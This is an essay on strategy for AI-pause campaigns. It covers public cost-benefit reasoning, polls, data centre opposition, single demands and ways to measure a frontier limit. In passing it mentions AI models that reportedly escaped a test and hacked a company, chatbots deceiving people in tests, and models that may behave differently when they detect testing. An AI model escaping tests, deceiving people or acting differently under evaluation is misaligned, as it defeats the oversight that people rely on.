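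The largest gap in the case for campaigning on near-term harms concerns what happens after people join. Many campaigners hope that concern about children or jobs will lead people to support limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that rules prompted by a chatbot scandal, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, could also help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that a campaign could instead achieve only age limits for chatbots, and that their hopes depend on campaigners deliberately connecting these harms to catastrophic risk.

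Some precedents are encouraging. The death of the British teenager Molly Russell, which a coroner partly attributed to online content, helped to produce the Online Safety Act, and Britain has since extended that law to AI chatbots. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session as SB 53, which requires leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But the timing doesn't show that concern about chatbots produced SB 53. None of these laws limits how capable an AI system may become.

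Engagious comes closest to testing the hope. Participants in its July round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and some of those policies, such as government tests and a kill switch, apply directly to dangerous systems. So people can accept some rules that might help prevent extinction without fearing it. The economist Abel Brodeur likewise found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation. But testing a system or regulating its electricity use is far less restrictive than halting development, and neither result shows that near-term concerns lead people to support a halt.

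Andy Masley, a writer who is worried about advanced AI, thinks the backlash against data centres could invite more people to think seriously about the technology but probably won't improve safety on its own. Leicht says in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement has to fit its message to the labour, environmental and anti-technology feelings it draws on, which could change its demands.

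An experiment could test the carry-over fairly cheaply. Researchers could give one group a near-term warning, another a warning about extinction, a third both and a fourth neither. Some weeks later, they could ask everyone to sign a real petition for a freeze and compare how many in each group signed. Until somebody does this, a campaign that leads with children's safety is taking a chance that its supporters will stay to back its other demands. A government could satisfy many of them with an age limit on chatbots, much as Reagan's return to negotiations seems to have satisfied many supporters of the nuclear freeze.

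## What restricting AI would cost ordinary people

A parent who joins a campaign over chatbots and children gives up almost nothing if the campaign wins an age limit. If the same campaign won a halt to new AI systems, that parent might wait longer for a medical treatment or lose part of a pension. People who join over a near-term harm may leave when they learn what they would lose under the larger demand. How many leave probably depends on how large the loss is, whether they notice it, who else shares it and how soon it comes.

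### A rule for when people accept a cost

As a rough rule, a person backs a measure if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is how likely the person thinks a harm is, *e* is the share of that risk the measure would remove, *L* is what the harm would cost them in money, and *c* is what the measure would cost them. These meanings differ somewhat from those in Olson's inequality, which was about the effort of joining a campaign.

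Suppose an office worker thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cost them $50,000 in lost earnings, and that a pause would remove 20% of that risk. The pause is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $500 to them. They should support it if it costs them $100 and oppose it if it costs $1,000.

Campaigners put most of their effort into raising *p*, but *e* matters just as much. An opponent who argues that China would carry on regardless is arguing that *e* is low. If the worker comes to believe that a pause would remove only 2% of the risk, the pause is worth $50 to them, and they should reject it even if it costs them only $100.

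A pause is worth far more if the harm it might prevent is death. American government agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they decide how much a safety rule may cost. At that value, with the same 5% and 20%, a pause would be worth over $100,000 to each person. Anyone who accepted those numbers would accept almost any plausible cost, so people who reject a pause because it would cost them a few hundred dollars probably doubt the danger or doubt that a pause would help.

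Few people do this multiplication, and the rule leaves out much of what they care about. Someone might refuse to pay $100 because AI executives would pay nothing, or accept $1,000 for the sake of their grandchildren. Someone else might not trust any government to run a pause. The rule also treats all costs alike, although people notice a new monthly charge far more than slightly slower wage growth.

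### How stated costs change support

The contrast between the Montreal and Kyoto treaties suggests that cost matters to governments. The best evidence that it matters to voters comes from an experiment in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012). In the summer of 2012, the researchers showed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States four pairs of imaginary climate agreements each and asked which agreement in each pair they preferred. The researchers randomly varied the terms, including the monthly cost to an average household, how many countries took part and who monitored them, so that they could isolate the effect of each.

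Cost affected people's support for an agreement more than any other term. People were 10 percentage points less likely to support an agreement that cost 1% of national income, or $107 a month for an American household, than one that cost 0.5%. At 2%, support was about 25 points lower than at 0.5%. Respondents who paid closer attention to the survey reacted more strongly to cost, so people probably didn't focus on it just because it was the easiest term to understand.

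These figures don't show how much support other policies would lose at a given cost. The same step from 0.5% to 1% of national income meant about $53 a month in the United States but only £15 in Britain, then worth about $24, yet support fell by similar amounts in both countries. People seem to have judged each sum more against the others on offer than against their own budgets. They were also choosing between two agreements, so a 10-point drop in how often they chose one doesn't mean a tenth of voters turned against climate action.

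The results fit the rule in two other ways. People who already favoured international action on climate change were much less sensitive to cost, as they should be if they see a greater danger. Support also rose by 15 points when 160 countries took part instead of 20, and it rose most among those same people, presumably because they thought a wider agreement would achieve more (a higher *e*).

Bechtel, Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout returned to this question in 2019. For their paper *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, they asked 2,000 people in each of three European countries about a carbon tax. People were more willing to bear the cost if other countries contributed too, according to ECONtribute, a German research cluster to which Bechtel belongs.

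Fairness affected support separately from cost. In the 2012 experiment, agreements that shared costs in proportion to emissions won 5 to 7 points more support than agreements under which only rich countries paid, even though all four of the respondents' countries would have paid either way. Good terms could also offset much of the support lost to high costs. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reports that better design raised support for a hypothetical agreement from 29% to 47% in the United States, and from a minority to a majority in the other three countries.

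People also object to some sacrifices more than others. In a German survey reported in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*, 30% of respondents had a very low willingness to pay more for climate policy, but only 15% had a very low willingness to give up personal freedoms for it. Researchers have also found that people prefer a steady cost to one that starts low and rises, even when the average is the same. A pause in AI development would fit that preference poorly, because the benefits people missed would probably grow the longer it lasted.

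### What a pause would take away

A halt to new frontier models would leave people with the chatbots they already have. Many people would notice a limit on existing tools, because it would immediately take something away from them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 34% of American adults had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and only 21% had not used it at all. People usually mind losing what they have more than missing out on what they have never had. PauseAI's demand concerns new systems, so it would affect today's users much less than the word "pause" might suggest.

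The benefits people would miss are harder to count. Sceptics of regulation argue that AI is already speeding up drug discovery and giving more people access to medical and legal expertise, and that premature rules would sacrifice these gains. Medicine is probably their most persuasive example. When Annenberg asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm, by 57% to 16%.

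If a treatment would save 20,000 lives a year, a pause that delayed it by one year would lead to 20,000 more deaths. Campaigners can reply that scientists could keep using existing models and specialised tools, and that drugs spend years in clinical trials no matter how quickly someone discovers them. Nobody can say which treatments a pause would delay, so nobody would know which patients had died because of it. A very large number of deaths could therefore go almost unnoticed.

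Goldman Sachs suggested in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. A year later Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the gain for the United States at around 1% over a decade. American output is roughly $90,000 a person. If a one-year pause delayed all the gains by a year, output per person would be about $600 a year lower on Goldman Sachs's figure, and $90 lower on Acemoglu's, until the economy caught up.

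The office worker who values a pause at $500 might therefore support or oppose it, depending on which economist they believe. Both estimates also predate the far more capable systems of 2026, so the loss could be greater than either suggests. But companies are still learning to use the models they have, and would keep doing so during a pause.

A pause on AI development could cost savers money within days. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the largest American technology companies had set aside a record $725 billion for investment this year, most of it for data centres. Their share prices depend partly on the expectation that AI will keep improving. If someone has $60,000 in a retirement fund, a third of it in such companies, and a pause cuts the value of those shares by 30%, they lose $6,000 on paper. A middle-aged voter could look up that loss the morning after the pause was announced.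 However, the shares might have fallen anyway, and people without savings would lose nothing directly.

President Trump and other opponents of restricting AI most often warn that the United States would lose ground to China. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls a pause "unilateral disarmament", arguing that foreign companies would overtake American ones and that the country would be worse at finding and fixing weaknesses in its software. The article does not quantify either effect. It is partly aimed at a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States. The objection is much weaker against a pause that China joins, though the article also doubts that any such treaty would work.

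Americans seem to find the race with China less important than their president does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half consider competing with China a highly important aim of AI policy, while most say the same of growing the economy. The argument about racing China may weaken support for a pause more by persuading people that a pause wouldn't work than by making them afraid of falling behind.

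### Polls with and without a trade-off

Large majorities tend to favour restricting AI in polls that don't mention what people would lose. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause in the summer of 2025, and 16% opposed it. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed halting work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place, but didn't mention anything that anyone would lose. In Bryson Gillette's poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds also favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

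Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults polled by Gallup wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that people would make sacrifices for safety, because 64% of Americans now think AI is moving too fast, and slower progress is hardly a sacrifice for them.

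CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet they were optimistic about scientific advances. The poll appeared in the same month as the alarming news that sent tens of thousands of people to PauseAI's British branch, but the typical American still wanted to keep AI's benefits.

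The AI Policy Institute, an American research group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. Support was lowest for testing the most capable models for threats to national security, and highest when voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation. A majority supported oversight in all eight wordings, though the 19-point range can't be attributed to wording alone because the questions also described different measures.

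The survey asked voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved such systems safe. This is close to the pause that two-thirds of Verasight's respondents favoured. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards.

| Poll | Restriction | Alternative | For the restriction | For the alternative |
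|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | Temporary pause | None; support or oppose | 67% | 16% opposed |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Speed, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

Many people who tell pollsters they support a pause may therefore want some action on AI, not necessarily a pause. If standards seem to offer most of the safety with fewer drawbacks, the rule predicts that these people will switch to supporting standards. But voters still supported stopping dangerous systems. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Whether that amounts to a pause depends on how soon a company could show this.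 The 82% figure is also probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

Hearing the case against regulation doesn't seem to change most people's minds about modest measures. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland presented 1,202 adults with arguments, including that regulation might harm innovation. Respondents were receptive to that argument, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for domestic AI regulation.

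None of these questions included a sum of money. Researchers could easily measure how cost affects support by using Bechtel and Scheve's method to offer people pairs of imaginary pauses that differ in length, in their effect on household income and in whether China takes part. Until then, the 67% figure is best read as support for a pause at an unstated cost.

### Why data centres are different

A data centre harms the people who live near it, and stopping one seems to cost them almost nothing. Residents think the harm is nearly certain and know that refusing permission would prevent all of it. If a household expects noise, higher bills and a less valuable home to cost it $2,000, then under the rule, refusal is worth close to $2,000 to that household.

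The number of active groups opposing data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026, across 49 states, according to another Fortune (2026) article. *Q1 2026* (2026), by the research firm Data Center Watch, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The firm's total for 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026. New York has since passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centres, while attempts in Maine and Oklahoma failed.

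"Blocked or delayed" covers very different outcomes. In an earlier summary from the same firm, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, only $18 billion of that total was blocked. Opposition also isn't the only cause of delay. Perhaps half of the data centres due to open in 2026 will be late, and *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) names trouble getting electricity as a big reason, alongside public resistance.

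Local data centres are unpopular, but polls differ on how unpopular. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports a Gallup poll from that March in which 71% of Americans opposed one in their area, 48% of them strongly, and only 7% were strongly in favour. An Annenberg poll at about the same time found only 49% opposed. Much of the gap is probably because Gallup offered no neutral option, which 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose. By July, opposition in Annenberg's polling had risen to 61%.

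Annenberg's two surveys give good reason to think that local costs drive opposition to data centres. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months, while views of AI's effect on the country and of government regulation hardly moved. Heavy AI users expected AI to do less harm to the country than others did, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of people who never used AI.

Two other results complicate this explanation. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, according to the advisory firm's report that Fortune covered in June, so most opponents are reacting to problems they expect or have heard about. The AI Policy Institute also found that support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety rules. Those rules included protections against extreme risks and retraining for workers,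 but nothing about water, noise or electricity bills. So about a fifth of voters seem to oppose the data centre partly because they object to uncontrolled AI.

When a community blocks a data centre, the landowner loses a sale, builders lose work and the local government loses tax revenue. President Trump has said that communities which refuse data centres are turning down "tremendous amounts of money", as TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reported. Gizmodo (2026) quotes a similar view, that most complaints exaggerate the costs of data centres and overlook their benefits. If a town of 5,000 households rejected a data centre that would have paid $10 million a year in tax, it would give up $2,000 per household every year, although no household would receive a bill for it. A real town's loss would depend on the tax breaks it had offered.

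People who use AI lose very little when one town refuses a data centre, because the company can build it in another town, which then gets the noise and the tax revenue. If nearly every town refused, computing power would become scarcer, and users everywhere might pay more or wait longer for better models. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is designed to have that effect. People who demand a local refusal may therefore give up little, but they would lose more if the whole country adopted the same measure, so enthusiasm for local refusals is weak evidence of support for a national halt.

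### Who puts a figure on the cost

A placard that reads "Freeze AI" doesn't include the cost, so supporters have to guess it, and an opponent can easily replace their guess. Suppose an office worker thinks a pause is worth $500 to them and vaguely assumes it would cost about $100. If an advertisement then claims that it would cost every household $1,000, the worker has a reason to oppose the pause, even though their views on the danger and on whether a pause would reduce it haven't changed. If the campaign has never published an estimate, the worker has nothing to compare the claim with.

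Opponents can make a pause sound hugely damaging without giving a figure. When they call it "unilateral disarmament", a campaigner has no arithmetic to correct. The phrase also implies that the United States would stop alone, which depends on the terms of the pause. A campaign that has never set out those terms will find it harder to show that the implication is wrong.

Publishing a cost estimate doesn't guarantee protection from political attack, as the Clinton administration learned over Kyoto. Bechtel and Scheve's results imply that stating a cost can also drive away supporters who had assumed there was none. A campaign that doesn't mention costs may look more popular in polls until an opponent with a large advertising budget brings them up. Nobody has tested whether people who hear a modest estimate from campaigners are less likely to believe an inflated one later.

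Compensation is another option. Fremstad, Mildenberger and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Rebates in Public Support for Carbon Taxes*, gave people in the United States and Switzerland personal estimates of what a carbon tax would cost them and what they would get back. Rebates raised support "absent political messaging", but any campaign to restrict AI will involve such messaging. A pause would also raise no revenue to pay for rebates.

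Campaigners could instead change the pause itself by exempting specialised tools for medical research, which would protect the benefit that Americans value most. They could also make the pause conditional on China's agreement. That would answer the objection that a pause is unilateral disarmament and, if people respond as they did to climate agreements, win more support. But each change would make the demand longer, and a campaign that wants one demand everybody can repeat has to keep it short.

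## What a single demand does for a campaign

Campaigners who cut a demand down to a few words lose the exemptions and conditions that might have made it easier to accept, but they hope to gain a bigger campaign and a message that is harder to garble. Research on older movements gives this hope some support, though less than activists often assume. For AI, nobody has agreed on what a freeze would count, a problem Forsberg did not have with nuclear weapons.

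### How one demand could help

Someone who worries about AI and wants to act has to work out what to ask for and whom to ask. A campaign with one demand has already answered both questions, and a new supporter can repeat the demand to a neighbour or a member of Congress without notes.

People can also share a demand without sharing a reason. Team Human's pledge page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, reads "We demand one thing: slow down AI." Three of the video creators who signed the pledge give different reasons. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cites the AI models that escaped a test and hacked a company in July 2026, Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. They might struggle to agree on a list of ten demands. An October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew support from an even wider political range. Prince Harry,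 the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon all signed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

A single demand gives politicians less room to avoid an answer. A candidate can tell any audience that AI safety matters, but has to say yes or no when a voter asks whether they support a ban. Irreplaceable, the American group behind the October walkout, plans to use the 2028 election to press candidates for commitments. In *Our Plan*, the group says it wants every politician who seeks the movement's support to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". Because these are three demands, a candidate could welcome the first two, public control and a fair economy, and stay vague about the slowdown.

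A single demand also lets supporters tell when they have won. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, points out that goals such as "the liberation of women" or "saving the environment" are so general that it is hard to judge whether a movement has succeeded. Members of a campaign to ban CFCs from spray cans can easily tell whether they have succeeded and, if not, how far they still have to go.

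### Fifty-three protest groups

The sociologist William Gamson made the best-known attempt to test whether narrow goals help groups succeed. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he sampled 53 groups that challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. Researchers coded each group's history on the same questions, including whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice and whether its constituents gained anything they had asked for. Twenty groups achieved both and 22 achieved neither. Six won gains without acceptance, and five won acceptance without gains.

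In his chapter on goals, "The strategy of thinking small", Gamson found that groups with one issue did better than groups with several, and that groups that wanted to displace their opponents nearly always failed.

The finding is less certain than the title suggests. If about half of the 53 groups had a single issue, their success rate would have to differ from the others' by roughly 27 percentage points to rule out chance. Groups that want to overthrow somebody also tend to have long programmes, so their ambition, rather than the number of their demands, may explain why they failed. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, reanalysed the same groups with methods that could weigh several factors at once. They found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established ones usually failed, and that groups with many strong alliances did better than those acting alone.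 Specific and limited goals still helped, but ranked fourth, behind these two factors and freedom from internal splits.

Other sociologists drew different conclusions from Gamson's data. In 1980 Jack Goldstone argued that a group's organisation and tactics hardly affected its chance of success, and that many groups won during national crises regardless of what they were doing. A year later, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross concluded that what protesters controlled, including their goals, mattered more than outside help. All these researchers used the same 53 groups, so their agreement that displacing an opponent is a poor goal counts as only one piece of evidence.

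Gamson's definition of success is also somewhat questionable. As Goldstone (2004) notes, Gamson counted a group's move from outsider to accepted participant as a form of success even if it achieved none of its policy goals. By that standard, a group has partly succeeded if its leaders meet regularly with the White House, even if companies carry on as before. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone should care mainly about whether the group achieves its policy goals.

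For AI campaigns, the study is more encouraging about "freeze" than about "abolish the AI companies", because a freeze would leave the companies in business. But executives whose plans depend on building superintelligence may see a permanent ban as a threat to replace them, and resist it accordingly.

### How clear protests affect lawmakers

The best direct evidence on clarity comes from *Loud and Clear* (Fassiotto and Soule, 2017), which compared women's protests reported in newspapers in the United States from 1961 to 1995 with the attention Congress paid to women's issues. Earlier researchers had treated protests as signals to lawmakers about what citizens want, and had found that stronger signals work better. Fassiotto and Soule confirmed this and also found that protests with a focused message were more likely to have an effect than protests with a scattered one.

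A lawmaker who sees 10,000 people march for one bill learns roughly how many voters care about that bill. If the same crowd carries placards about twelve subjects, the lawmaker can't tell whether 10,000 people care about each subject or fewer than a thousand do. The London march of February 2026 was closer to the second case, with illustrators, parents and opponents of data centres all taking part.

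Fassiotto and Soule measured congressional attention, and Congress can hold hearings for years without passing anything. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since protesters tend to gather behind a bill when it is close to a vote, and Congress would have discussed that bill anyway. Thirty-five years of data on one movement can't fully separate these two explanations.

An experiment by Wouters and Walgrave (2017), *Demonstrating Power*, avoids that problem. It showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration and varied how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters seemed. The protesters' numbers and unity, meaning whether they agreed among themselves, had the largest effects on how important the politicians thought the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do. The experiment measured only immediate reactions to a news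 clip, and protesters can agree on ten demands as well as on one. Still, the result suggests that a crowd of 300 can make up a little for its small size by agreeing.

Specialists mostly agree that clear demands help a movement. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics named infighting and a "lack of clear political objectives" as the most important internal threats to movements. But Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, a summary of research, found only limited evidence that a clear and consistent message helps. Some political scientists also doubt that protest does much to shape legislators' agendas. In *The Public, the Protester, and the Bill*, Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters expected it to have no direct effect on those agendas and at most to amplify what the public already cared about. If so, a clear demand on AI would help most once voters rank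 AI higher among their concerns than they do now.

### What AI campaigners have asked for

Campaigners have put at least half a dozen different demands to the public since 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes two of the best known, both from letters organised by the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023, signatories of the first letter called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. In October 2025, signatories of the second called for a prohibition on superintelligence that would end only with scientific consensus and public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the second letter by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its AI Safety Newsletter.

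In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority", as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it without changing their plans. The statement was very effective at showing that experts took the danger seriously, and researchers and journalists still cite it, but it gave supporters who wanted to act on it nothing to ask for.

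Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the most detailed demand, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, or steps of arithmetic. The table sets the demands side by side, along with the data centre bill that Sanders proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March.

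| Demand | What would stop | For whom | Until when | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023: "immediately pause for at least 6 months" | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | "Public and verifiable", with no method; governments to step in if labs refuse |
| Extinction statement, May 2023: "should be a global priority" | Nothing | Nobody | No period | Nothing to check |
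| Superintelligence statement, October 2025: "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, with "strong public buy-in" | No method |
| Data centre bill, March 2026: "A moratorium is hereby imposed" | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Builders in the United States | Until Congress passes a broad AI law that expressly ends the moratorium | Building sites are easy to see |
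| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI | Anyone in the United States | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new department has staff and rules | The department reviews plans and approves releases; up to 20 years in prison for violations |
| Irreplaceable's slogan, autumn 2026: "Freeze AI Now" | AI development | No one named in the slogan | At the walkout, until the public and Congress could set guardrails | No method in the slogan |
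| Team Human pledge, 2026: "a global slowdown through international agreements" | Nothing outright; development would slow | The United States, China and other major nations | Until people work out how to stay in control | Tracking of AI chips and an international watchdog |

The demands with the most support are the least specific about how compliance would be checked, partly because an open letter has to fit on a page. Some campaigners give the details elsewhere, though few people who sign a two-sentence pledge will have read them. Team Human, for example, compares tracking AI chips to tracking the ingredients for nuclear weapons, and calls for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide.

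A campaign can also drift between demands while keeping the same supporters. Irreplaceable invites people to sign "the demand: Freeze AI Now", and KQED reported that people at its walkout wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. Its home page instead lists a slowdown, which Irreplaceable explains as preventing the development of systems that pose existential risks. A slowdown lets development continue and a freeze stops it, while preventing certain systems from ever existing is closer to a ban. The timetable is also loose. Under *Our Plan*, the group would convene a coalition in 2027 to develop a shared federal agenda and win binding rules by 1 January 2030, more than three years after the walkout for a freeze "now". Forsberg, by contrast, wrote the proposal before the coalition existed.

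This matters when a hostile interviewer asks what exactly would be frozen, though it need not matter at a rally, where a slogan has to attract people.

### Nothing to count

A nuclear freeze had an obvious object, since satellites can photograph missile silos. The companies that made CFCs could report their output in tonnes.

AI has no such unit. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy in minutes, so counting models would achieve little. Developers also improve their systems in several ways at once, by using more computing power, finding training methods that get more out of each chip, adding further stages of training, and connecting models to tools such as web browsers. A rule that blocks one of these methods leaves developers free to use the others. And no event comparable to a country's first nuclear test marks the point when an ordinary AI system becomes dangerous.

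Data centres are AI's closest equivalent to missile silos because people can count them, which helps to explain why they have become a target. The moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would be fairly easy to enforce. Its text, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, covers building or upgrading "all new AI data center projects". But a company could go on training more capable models in the centres it already has, so the number of data centres is only an indirect measure of the danger people fear.

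### Computing power, capability tests and perplexity

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count computing power. Training a model takes roughly six operations for each of its adjustable settings, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text:

operations ≈ 6 × settings × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^25 operations. A company knows this figure before training starts, so a regulator could refuse permission in advance. Training also needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find.

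Choosing the number is harder. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The Sanders–Casar threshold would therefore cover new models of that size, although the leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable. Another Senate bill defines "advanced" as more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary on Congress Docket, which is ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold for the same word. The right number also changes over time. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who stayed just under the limit could, after two years, build a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing.

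A legal test based on capability directly addresses what people worry about. The Sanders–Casar bill would prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Chatbots already deceive people in some tests, so a strict regulator might apply this clause to products on sale.

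Even with a careful definition, a legislator would have to decide whether "human performance" means that of an average adult or the best specialist, and which tasks to include. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, which is a lower bar than exceeding it. Testing is also difficult, because nobody can test a system before it exists, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

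OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another yardstick on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing companies by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. After the main stage of training, called pretraining, testers show the model a passage it has never seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The "loss" is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity follows from it:

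loss = −average of ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both measures. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and that its models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between those points. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

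Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a measure, because it falls when a company finds better methods as well as when it buys more chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who makes this argument but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

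Companies can't yet compare their scores. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one divides the passage into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. That difference is larger than OpenAI's improvement since GPT-3.5, and it comes only from how the models divide the text.

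Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies also use different test passages. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code, which keeps the answers out of the training data but means outsiders can't repeat the test. If everyone used one public passage, a company could raise or lower its score as it wished by training on that passage. An independent tester with a secret passage could avoid both problems.

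Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a basis for limits. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. In his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability, a difference developers added after pretraining. He also argued that companies could game the measure.

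Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Because high scores are an imperfect guide to what a model has learned, a badly chosen limit could make the remaining progress riskier. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer one measure over another, but the two models with equal losses are strong evidence for his point. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for an answer to this objection, provided somebody specifies the measurements.

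Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more possible measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee what AI agents do, and how the company divides its computing power. These describe a company better than any single number, but none of them would work as a slogan on a placard, and neither would "no model below a loss of 0.70".

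### Too blunt to enact

Turning a slogan into law requires definitions, and each one gives a potential supporter a reason to leave. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency. He sees arguments for a pause, even one lasting years. Yet Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill within hours. He did not object to Sanders's short post calling for a global pause, but he thought a permanent ban by one country was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also called the bill naive about how hard it is to measure AI, and feared that this difficulty would let authoritarians manipulate the rules.

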